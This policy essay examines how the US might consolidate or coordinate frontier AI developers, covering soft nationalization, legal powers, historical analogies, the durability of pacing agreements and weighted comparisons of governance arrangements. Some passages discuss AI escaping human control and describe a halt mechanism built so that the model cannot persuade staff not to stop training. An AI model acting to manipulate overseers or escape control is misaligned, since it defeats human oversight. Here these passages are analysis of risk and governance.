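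Only the last two steps directly reduce the number of frontier projects. But a government that owned a large part of every developer could also push them to merge by voting its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and place the taxed shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). If the shares carried votes, the fund could block any merger and would need very few allies to approve one.

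A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon turned into one about who controls AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Defense officials thought a supplier should not be able to veto lawful uses. Claw Times, summarizing an article in The Atlantic, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms.

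### Soft nationalization

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) distinguishes total nationalization, in which the government takes full ownership of a company, from soft nationalization, in which it gradually increases its control through many separate measures and may never own anything. The paper describes thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Those for compute range from a duty to report large clusters of chips to public ownership of the clusters. Those for shareholding range from a minority stake, through a "golden share" that gives the government a veto over major decisions, to a complete buyout.

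Cheng and Katzke expect the United States to adopt these measures as its security concerns grow, and to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort. They give three reasons.

- Officials believe that private competition gave the United States its lead in AI.
- The largest AI developers belong to corporations worth more than $1 trillion each, whose other businesses depend on their models.
- The government could probably get the control it wants at much lower cost.

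A reader of their essay objected that these reasons treat AI like an ordinary technology, and that officials who became very worried about superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. One of the writers replied that owning AI is different from controlling it, so even a worried government might gain little from ownership. The writer also predicted that officials would take years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try the milder measures in the meantime.

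Events since 2024 mostly support the prediction of gradual change. The Cairo Review describes a government that already tests models before release and, in June 2026, temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Officials, cloud companies and the developer seem to have improvised the decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to make it.

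Soft nationalization can also conceal how centralized AI has become. If one office approved every developer's training runs, staff and customers, several companies would still exist, but they could do little to check the government or one another. Another reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay wondered whether the government could gain as much control informally, without announcing it. That would be the least legitimate method, because nobody could challenge orders that officials didn't admit giving.

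### What American law allows

No American statute gives the president a general power to order competing companies to merge, but several give narrower powers that could have a similar effect.

The president might use the Defense Production Act to claim the newest chips for one project, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. But to control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that national defense depends on it, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority defense order for something it does not supply, so Anthropic could argue that it may refuse an order for a model without safeguards because it does not supply one. The original 1950 act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

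jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points out that governments have mostly used the act to redirect physical goods, such as strategic minerals. AI developers increasingly resemble heavy industry, because they control land, power and computers. The comparison works well for chips and badly for researchers, who can resign.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it to cut off a developer's foreign investors, but not to order a merger of American companies. A 1948 military draft law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether a trained model counts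 as either.

President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later because no law authorized the seizure. A president who merged AI companies by emergency order would probably face the same objection. But the companies might obey before a court ruled, because they depend on the government for contracts, permits and export licenses.

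**Compensation.** The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and strict regulation can also count as a taking. According to *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an anonymous legal overview, courts consider the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The government could therefore owe companies a large sum for forcing them to share their models, even if the companies stayed private.

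### What Congress and the White House have proposed

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the bill that people cite most often on nationalization. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One of the program's eight tasks is to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. The department would send Congress a plan within 360 days and update it every year. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could nationalize a company.

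The bill's lesser-known provisions might do more to prepare for a merger. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the Secretary of Energy asked for them, and could not release a model without taking part in the program. Refusal would cost at least $1 million a day. The department could end up holding the weights of every American frontier model in one place, which would make them easier to combine and more attractive to steal. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

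The bill had not left committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. The Cairo Review reports that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn used the same phrase about nationalization, and interprets it as contingency planning.

Under Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, a new federal department could order companies to modify a dangerous system or make it inoperative, and companies that broke the law could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Forfeiture would take models from those companies, but the bill is meant to stop superintelligence, not to build it in a public project.

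President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its charter calls for a review of how the government learns about AI incidents and for ways to strengthen its response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force therefore has no new power to merge or seize companies.

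According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force has already told developers to report incidents. In November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its six jobs, none of which is consolidating the industry. These offices could still make a later takeover easier, because they give a few officials close to the president information about developers.

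### Railroads, radio and weapons

The US government has run an industry as one system, helped create a dominant company, and encouraged its own suppliers to merge. Competition returned quickly only in the first case.

**Railroads, 1917–1920.** American railroads could not handle the traffic of the First World War, and loaded freight cars piled up around the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railroads on 28 December 1917, two days after announcing that he would. Congress had given presidents this wartime power 16 months earlier, so he could act quickly. The new Railroad Administration ran competing lines as one system, sharing cars and terminals. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover. It also required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty.

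The government's manager asked to extend federal control of the railroads by five years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership. Congress refused both, and the owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920. Federal control had cost taxpayers more than $1 billion. The railroads competed again, but under tighter regulation. Regulators spent the 1920s planning to combine them into a few large systems, but the owners never agreed to the plan.

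**RCA, 1919.** The US Navy ran most American radio stations during the First World War, but Congress rejected its request for a permanent monopoly. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company. Navy officers persuaded General Electric to set up an American company instead. General Electric bought Marconi's American business and created the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). An admiral later attended RCA's board meetings as the government's representative.

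By 1921 RCA had pooled about 2,000 radio patents with General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company. Many companies sold radios, but much of the industry paid RCA royalties. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and in 1932, 13 years after the government had helped create RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in it. RCA remained a powerful owner of patents long after that.

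**Defense companies after 1993.** Military spending fell after the Cold War, and at a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told the heads of the largest suppliers that the government could not support them all. One guest called it "the Last Supper". Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In 1998 the government tried to stop the consolidation by suing to block Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that the number of major aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, and called the loss of competition a security risk.

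Falling budgets would have caused some of these mergers anyway. The companies that merged have not separated, and competition has come mainly from newcomers. Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in 2006 and launched nearly all military satellites until the Air Force approved SpaceX in 2015.

| | Railroads | RCA | Defense companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Wartime statute | Persuasion | Persuasion and antitrust approval |
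| Owners stayed separate | Yes | No | No |
| End date | Yes | No | No |
| Competition returned | After 26 months | Partly, after 13 years | Only where newcomers entered |

The contrast between the three cases favors temporary control rather than permanent mergers, though three cases are too few to prove a rule. An AI merger would be harder to reverse than the railroad takeover, because researchers would still know each other's methods after a split. The government was also much stronger than the companies in all three cases, but it might not have that advantage over a project that had built AGI.

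### Waiting until AI is dangerous

The best argument for merging developers only at a threshold is that competition is useful until then. Rival companies check one another's power and try different approaches to safety, and the government learns which of them it can trust. If the dangerous capability never arrives, no takeover is needed. An early merger would also give one group more time to abuse its position.

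Suppose a single project carries a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to seize power. Merging five years too early would add a risk of about 5%. Suppose also that waiting has a 20% chance of bringing the merger too late, and that being late raises the risk of disaster by 30 percentage points. Waiting would then add 6 points of risk, so merging early would be slightly better. If the chance of being late were 10%, waiting would add only 3 points and would be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the decision depends on how reliably a government could act in time.

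The government may learn about the danger too late to respond. The Cairo Review lists loss of visibility, such as officials discovering a training run too late, among the events that could push Washington toward takeover. A threshold might encourage concealment, since a company that expects to lose its business if a test is positive has a reason to avoid the test. Guaranteed compensation would weaken this motive, and embedded evaluators would make concealment harder. Tests can also raise false alarms, which is another reason to start with a pause.

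A sudden merger of American laboratories could look to China like preparation for a final race. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats AI mainly as a competitive asset, Beijing will see every tie between a laboratory and the government as evidence of containment. Both governments might then form closer ties with their developers. A merger meant to slow AI development would threaten China less than one meant to win the race, but China would need a way to tell which it was. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a project at a national laboratory to develop methods of verifying international limits on AI. It could work with foreign scientists because it would be separate from the secret AGI project.

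A merger law written with one president in mind will also be available to whoever holds office next. The current administration's priorities suggest that it would use a merger to race. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and his Force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump does not share experts' fears of losing control of AI and that he says nobody can put the brakes on its development.

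Such powers face opposition from both parties. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, libertarians such as Senator Rand Paul and liberals such as Senator Chuck Schumer have criticized Trump's interventions in private companies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that "a narrow few" already decide who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. A merger would also give those few people control over development.

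### What a legitimate order needs

Congress should pass a law authorizing these mergers before there is an emergency. Wilson could take over the railroads in two days because a statute authorized it, whereas Truman lost the steel mills in court because he had no such statute. The law should name the capabilities that justify an order, require an independent panel to find that a developer has reached them, and limit what the president may take. It should also let the companies challenge an order in court immediately, with any pause in training staying in effect during the case. The Supreme Court decided the steel case within two months, which may be fast enough, but only if training has stopped.

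Compensation could work as it did for the railroads, with the government paying to use a business without buying it. Buying three companies worth $1 trillion each would cost $3 trillion, more than two-fifths of annual federal spending. Temporary control of their frontier training would cost much less, and the companies could keep competing to sell their existing products. The railroad formula would need to change, because past income would be a poor measure of value for developers that have invested heavily in models they have not yet sold. Congress could instead have an independent appraiser value each business as it stood before the government announced the takeover.

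Government control of the railroads also had a natural end date, because wars usually end in a treaty, but dangerous AI will not become safe on a particular day. An order merging AI companies should therefore lapse after a year unless both houses of Congress vote to renew it, and each company should keep its shares, patents and accounts separate so that it can leave. Someone outside the project would also have to control the chips to enforce the deadline.

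The merged project would then need its own safeguards. Drawing partly on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it could stop dangerous work.

1. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run immediately through a designated colleague. That colleague has no contact with the model, which might otherwise talk them out of stopping.
2. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board has the final decision. The president can also order a halt.
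3. Before training resumes, the team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.
4. The board must approve by a supermajority.

The board would hold similar votes before and after pre-training, before the project used a model internally, and before a model received new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects long pauses. She thinks a single project could keep to its pause rules more easily than companies can, because no domestic rival would gain from its caution. Foreign rivals could still gain from it, so leaders should plan for the possibility that they have to give up the race.

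She models the board on the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That body has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AI board would have binding powers, whereas the nuclear body can only make recommendations. She also proposes a team that estimates the risk at each stage and a separate group of auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general who reports to Congress.

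These safeguards are much stronger against accidents than against a coup. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves power concentration out of her study, although she would limit the board to questions of technical safety. The board could stop a reckless training run, but it would have no authority to intervene if a president used a technically safe model against political opponents. The president might also be able to fire its members, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. The law would need separate limits on military and police use of the project's models, and courts, legislators and foreign partners would need access to capable AI that the project could not switch off.

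### How ordered mergers meet the two standards

By the survival standard, an ordered merger could be one of the strongest ways to end a domestic race. It would bind companies that refused to cooperate, let one authority halt every American frontier project, and bring government protection for model weights. It would also reduce the number of dangerous training runs, unless the merged project carried out every run its members had planned. But the order would have to come in time, and it would not bind China. If the administration giving the order saw coming second as the main danger, the merger could make disaster more likely.

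A merger ordered today would have little legitimacy, because the order would stretch laws that Congress wrote for other purposes and would have no end date and few protections against political abuse. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects both central management and public ownership of AI. That position is reasonable for most AI, but it offers little help if several companies are close to building something that could escape human control. Temporary federal control of frontier training, under a law like the one for the railroads, would be much more legitimate than an improvised merger and easier to undo than full nationalization. Even so, people in other countries would have no vote, and the arrangement would depend on a president willing to hand the companies back.

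## Whether intermediate arrangements last

Many people doubt that any arrangement between one project and open competition can last. Some expect it to become a monopoly, and others expect it to collapse into an open race. If either group is right, a government that sets up a licensing scheme or approves a pacing agreement is only delaying that outcome. Delay may be enough, though, because an arrangement needs to last only until AI is no longer so dangerous, and nobody knows how long that will be.

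### Two arguments for collapse

The argument that development will end in a monopoly has three premises, and any one of them would be enough.

1. Frontier training becomes so expensive that the market can support only one developer.
2. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader uses its better models to pull further ahead until nobody can catch up.
3. Governments decide that AGI is too important for their security to leave to competing companies, and merge them.

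The argument for an open race also has three.

1. Each member of an agreement gains by cheating while the others hold back.
2. Outsiders catch up, so the members give up their lead for nothing.
3. The governments that support the arrangement change their minds.

The monopoly argument applies to every arrangement with several developers, but the open-race argument applies mostly to those that require developers to give up speed. A company has little reason to leave a group that only shares warnings about hackers, for example.

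Some people conclude from the monopoly argument that a single project is inevitable, so its supporters should start designing a good one now. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought agree that an early start would be better if centralization were certain, but they don't think it is. Even a strong case for each premise falls short of certainty. If each of the three premises had an independent 30% chance of coming true before AGI, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 66%. Monopoly would then be likely, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance that a single project was avoidable.

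### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could. Water supply is a common example, because a second set of pipes under the same street costs a lot and reaches no new customers. AI is similar in that training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models would tend toward natural monopoly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. Fourteen months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and described competition as fierce. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might become concentrated, because spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, which reduces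 the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the spending.

Forethought's researchers similarly argue that a second project can enter and still cover its costs if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. This test should use revenue minus the cost of running the models. Suppose total revenue exceeds running costs by $15 billion a year, and each developer must spend $4 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. The market can then support three developers. If training costs triple every year while the $15 billion only doubles, the market can support two developers after one year and one after two years. If both triple, it can still support three.

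Price cuts would leave less room than this, because rivals compete away some of the revenue. Other developers can survive without making money from AI. Meta, for example, gave away its Llama models without hurting its advertising business.

Forethought's researchers add that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending, and that antitrust law makes monopolies harder to form. That safeguard is limited, because American law can block a merger but lets a company become a monopoly by building a better product. Companies can also get much of the benefit of a merger without one. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier training was an important reason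 for these deals.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training costs are small compared with demand. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' questions and more than $13 billion in expected OpenAI revenue for 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that catching up is cheap. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. Large increases in compute also bring fairly small gains in ability, so a follower with much less compute can come close to the leader. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib say railroads would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying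 track had fallen as fast.

The DeepSeek figure leaves out the research behind the model, as they acknowledge. A bigger limitation is that their argument shows only that followers can keep up, not that several companies can lead. A market with one leader and ten low-cost followers six months behind it would be good for customers. But the leader alone would decide when the world first faced each new danger, so in terms of safety the market would be much like a single project.

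Recent evidence mostly points to continued rivalry. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, partly because a few companies control the chips and cloud services that every developer needs.

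### A leader that pulls away

Korinek and Vipra describe a second route to monopoly that does not depend on costs, an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and its AI lets it work one and a half times as fast as its closest rival. Its lead grows by half a month every month, so after a year it is eight months ahead. Korinek and Vipra expect the loop to continue only if progress does not become much harder.

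A follower can weaken the loop by using the leader's own products in its research. The loop's strength therefore depends on the gap between the models the leader uses internally and the best ones its rivals can buy or download. For this reason, Forethought's researchers want rules that make a leader sell access to its models, and a leader that stopped releasing its best models would be especially worrying. Korinek and Vipra likewise suggest requiring leading companies to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools.

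These rules would have to take effect before the loop became strong, because a developer far enough ahead might be able to ignore them. The rules would also help followers build dangerous models sooner. The main bills in Congress are about testing and blocking models, so they would do little to stop a careful leader from pulling away.

The lead among AI developers has changed often so far. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now far enough ahead that other developers will struggle to catch them. If so, there may soon be two leaders, who could still check each other.

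On the third route, Forethought's researchers reply that a government can be heavily involved in AI through defense contracts and partnerships without merging the companies. This fits events in 2026, when the US government restricted a model, negotiated an accord and created a task force but left the companies separate. A serious disaster could quickly lead the government to merge them.

### When cheating pays

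Suppose two companies agree to develop AI slowly. In each round, a company earns C if both keep the agreement, N if both race, and D if it races alone. Each company keeps the agreement until the other races, and then races forever. The discount factor, δ, is how much a dollar in the next round is worth today.

1. Keeping the agreement is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating is worth D now and N in every later round, or D + δN/(1 − δ).
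3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

If D is 18, C is 10 and N is 4, the discount factor must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57, for the agreement to last. With a factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 100 and cheating is worth 54.

But if each round has a 40% chance of being the last, a dollar in the next round is worth only 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, dollars now. Keeping the agreement is then worth 21.7 and cheating 22.7, so the agreement fails. With these payoffs, the agreement holds only if the chance that each round is the last is no more than about 36%.

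AGI could end the game in this sense, because a company that built it first might get so far ahead that its rival could no longer punish it by racing. The threat that held the agreement together would then be gone. AGI also raises the reward for cheating. If D were 100, the bar would be 0.94, and cheating would be the better choice even if the game were certain to continue.

If racing could kill everyone, however, N is much lower, and companies have more reason to keep the agreement. The approach of AGI therefore strengthens or destroys an agreement depending on whether executives see AGI mainly as a danger or a prize.

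| Situation | D | C | N | Factor needed | Actual factor | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game is sure to continue | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Each round has a 40% chance of being the last | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.54 | No |
| 40% chance, but partners notice cheating in half the time | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 40% chance, and a regulator fines cheaters 5 | 13 | 10 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.54 | Yes |
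| 40% chance, and racing could cause a disaster | 18 | 10 | −6 | 0.33 | 0.54 | Yes |
| The game is sure to continue, but cheating wins a huge prize | 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 | No |

A round lasts as long as a company takes to notice cheating and respond. In the third row, verification by evaluators halves that time, so each round has about a 23% chance of being the last, and the agreement holds again. Speed therefore matters as much as accuracy. An evaluator who reports a violation after a year may be too late, even with perfect evidence.

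Verification also helps an agreement get started. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow.

An agreement that meets the formula's condition can last, but it won't necessarily. Two companies that expect each other to race will both race, whatever the discount factor. Evaluators also make mistakes, so a sensible agreement would punish a first violation with a few months of racing instead of ending forever. But a milder punishment gives companies less reason to comply.

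A fixed end date also undermines an agreement. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both companies will cheat in it. Knowing this, they have no reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first round. An agreement that expires after a year unless the companies renew it is safer, as long as they expect to renew it.

### Outsiders, China and changes of government

Members of an agreement can't deter outsiders by threatening to end it. The OECD reports that nearly all leading models come from the United States or China, so an agreement among American companies would leave out their main foreign competitors. It would also leave out any American developer that refused to sign.

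If the leaders stopped while developers of open models kept going at the same speed, those developers would catch up in about four months, less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Catching up would also get cheaper during the pause. If the leaders stopped at a model that cost $10 billion to train, and the cost of training an equally capable model kept halving every eight months, an outsider could match it for $2.5 billion after 16 months.

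Followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and released models. Overtaking the leaders would also be much harder than catching them, because an outsider would have to pay for its own frontier training. Chinese developers also have trouble getting enough advanced chips. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that China's latest state fund for its chip industry was worth $47.5 billion, but that the country still struggled to close the gap with the world's leaders. A pacing agreement could let members speed up again once an outsider came within, say, two months of the frontier. This would shorten the pause but give members less reason to leave.

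The low cost of catching up is the best evidence against a natural monopoly, and it also makes a long pause difficult. The two arguments that intermediate arrangements collapse therefore partly undermine each other, since outsiders can't be both too far behind to compete and about to catch up. Both arguments could still be right at different times, for example if competitors raced closely for several years until one of them automated its research and pulled away.

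Political support is also unreliable. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order less than 15 months after it was issued. A law would be harder to reverse because Congress would have to repeal it, but a hostile administration could still enforce it weakly. Support for restraint can also grow, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 may be more willing to regulate than the last one.

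### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, divided AI capabilities into levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research center. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

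Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up.

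Anthropic (2026) also blamed unclear tests, slow government action and the difficulty of some safeguards. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this was not enough to show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic thought a single company might be unable to meet the security standards it had planned for later models. The research organization RAND has said that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

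The new policy still promises delays, but they depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead |
| Every competitor near that level has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
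| The race is close and one competitor is careless | No delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but it follows from the others. It is also close to the kind of race that is especially dangerous in most of the models.

Anthropic's old pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did gave them no reason to hold back. A conditional promise could support cooperation if other companies made similar ones and evaluators could check them. But Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so one careless company could release Anthropic from it.

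People disagree about how firm the original pledge was. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that earlier writing about such policies had generally included "escape clauses". Another replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be strange if it applied only when other companies delayed too.

Anthropic's policy no longer includes its strongest original commitment, the promise to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it later delayed its next model's pretraining. The policy also had some lasting influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

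The case is good evidence that a company will not accept a serious disadvantage for long if its rivals are free to continue. It is weaker evidence about cheating, because no rival had promised Anthropic anything.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are also only a partial test. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted to improve its own security and safety rather than to keep a promise to a rival. A company months ahead of most followers can stop for a few weeks and stay ahead of them. Nobody yet knows whether a leading company would stop for a year.

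### How long cartels and arms treaties last

Cartels show that competitors can restrain themselves for years. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. The biggest challenges were new competitors and the need to revise the terms as conditions changed. Both problems would be severe in AI, where the best model changes every few months.

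A cartel can also survive without restraining its members much. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, collectively produced more than its members' quotas allowed 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, yet it still exists. Members of a pacing agreement might likewise keep meeting and publishing reports long after they had stopped slowing down.

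Arms treaties are a closer comparison because the parties both fear each other and want an advantage. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which are hard to hide. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. In the meantime the navies competed to build cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. AI developers under a cap on training compute could similarly compete to develop better training methods.

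The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet and American inspectors visit each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it wanted.

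Inspections helped the missile treaty work for decades, but they did not save it from an accusation of cheating, the growth of a power outside the treaty and a change of government in Washington. The two superpowers also expected to face each other for many years, so each could count on being able to respond if the other cheated. AI developers who think one of them will soon build AGI don't have that assurance. An agreement between them would be more likely to last if they made it, and let inspectors in, while AGI still seemed several years away.

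## Comparing and combining the arrangements

The table grades each arrangement on its effects on survival and legitimacy and on how long it would last, assuming that the leading American developers take part. Duration matters because a pause that collapses after a month does little good, and an abuse of power that nobody can end does lasting harm. Every entry is a judgment based on arguments and a few historical cases, and reasonable people would disagree with some of them.

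| Arrangement | Survival | Legitimacy | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Weak: careful developers fall behind | Fair: rivals check one another, but outsiders have no say | Fair: a leader could pull away |
| Joint safety research | Fair: it finds shared flaws, but nobody can order a pause | Good: members gain little power over others | Good: members gain little by leaving |
| Private pacing agreement | Fair: a company can delay a model and keep its place | Weak: no law authorizes it | Weak: cheating can pay, and outsiders catch up |
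| Licensing | Good: one authority can halt every domestic developer | Good: courts and legislatures can overrule it | Fair: a hostile administration could stop enforcing it |
| Public compute, no cap on private chips | Weak: developers can train elsewhere | Good: more people can build AI | Fair: it depends on budgets and donated chips |
| Public compute with a cap | Good: the operator can stop dangerous runs | Fair: every developer depends on the operator | Weak: companies would fight a cap that idled their chips |
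| Shared base model | Fair: it ends one race but not the race in later training | Fair: many sellers depend on one supplier | Fair: the supplier could outgrow its limits |
| Staged trigger | Fair: it works only if the tests do | Fair: the public can object in advance | Weak: companies bargain promises away as AGI gets closer |
| Temporary merger under a statute | Good: it binds companies that refuse to cooperate | Fair: it has limits and an end date | Fair: a president might not hand the companies back |
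| Permanent single project | Good: it ends the domestic race | Weak: it could ignore its checks | Good: nobody might be strong enough to end it |

Licensing is the only arrangement with good grades for both survival and legitimacy. Its survival grade depends on the authority being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If the authority can't, licensing might do no more for survival than open competition, and joint research into better tests would help more. The single project's survival grade depends on China not speeding up in response. The project's strong durability is much of the reason for its weak legitimacy grade.

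### How the ranking depends on weights

Suppose a permanent single project would cut the chance of catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control to AI, by 4 percentage points more than licensing would. Suppose it would also raise the chance of entrenched illegitimate power, meaning rule by people whom nobody authorized and nobody can remove, by 6 points more. The single project would then be better only if entrenched illegitimate power is less than two-thirds (4/6) as bad as catastrophe.

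Adding a temporary merger as a third option changes the result. The numbers below are invented, and each score is the reduction in catastrophe risk minus w times the added risk of entrenched power.

| Option | Cut in catastrophe risk | Added risk of entrenched power | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0.67 | Score if w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 3 points | 1 point | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
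| Temporary merger | 5 points | 3 points | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Permanent single project | 7 points | 7 points | 4.9 | 2.3 | −1.4 |

Someone who is indifferent between licensing and a single project should prefer the merger to both. The merger is the best option for any w between 0.5 and 1, because it provides five-sevenths of the single project's safety benefit with only three-sevenths of its added danger. If the merger provided 4 points of safety and added 5 points of danger, it would not be the best option for any w.

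**Takeover risk.** Suppose a single project would remove a fifth of the catastrophe risk that licensing leaves. If that risk is 20%, the project removes 4 points, as in the example. If it is below 10%, as Forethought estimates, the project removes less than 2 points and is worthwhile only if entrenched illegitimate power is less than a third as bad as catastrophe (w below a third). If it is 50%, the project removes 10 points and could be worthwhile even to someone who thinks such power is one and a half times as bad as catastrophe.

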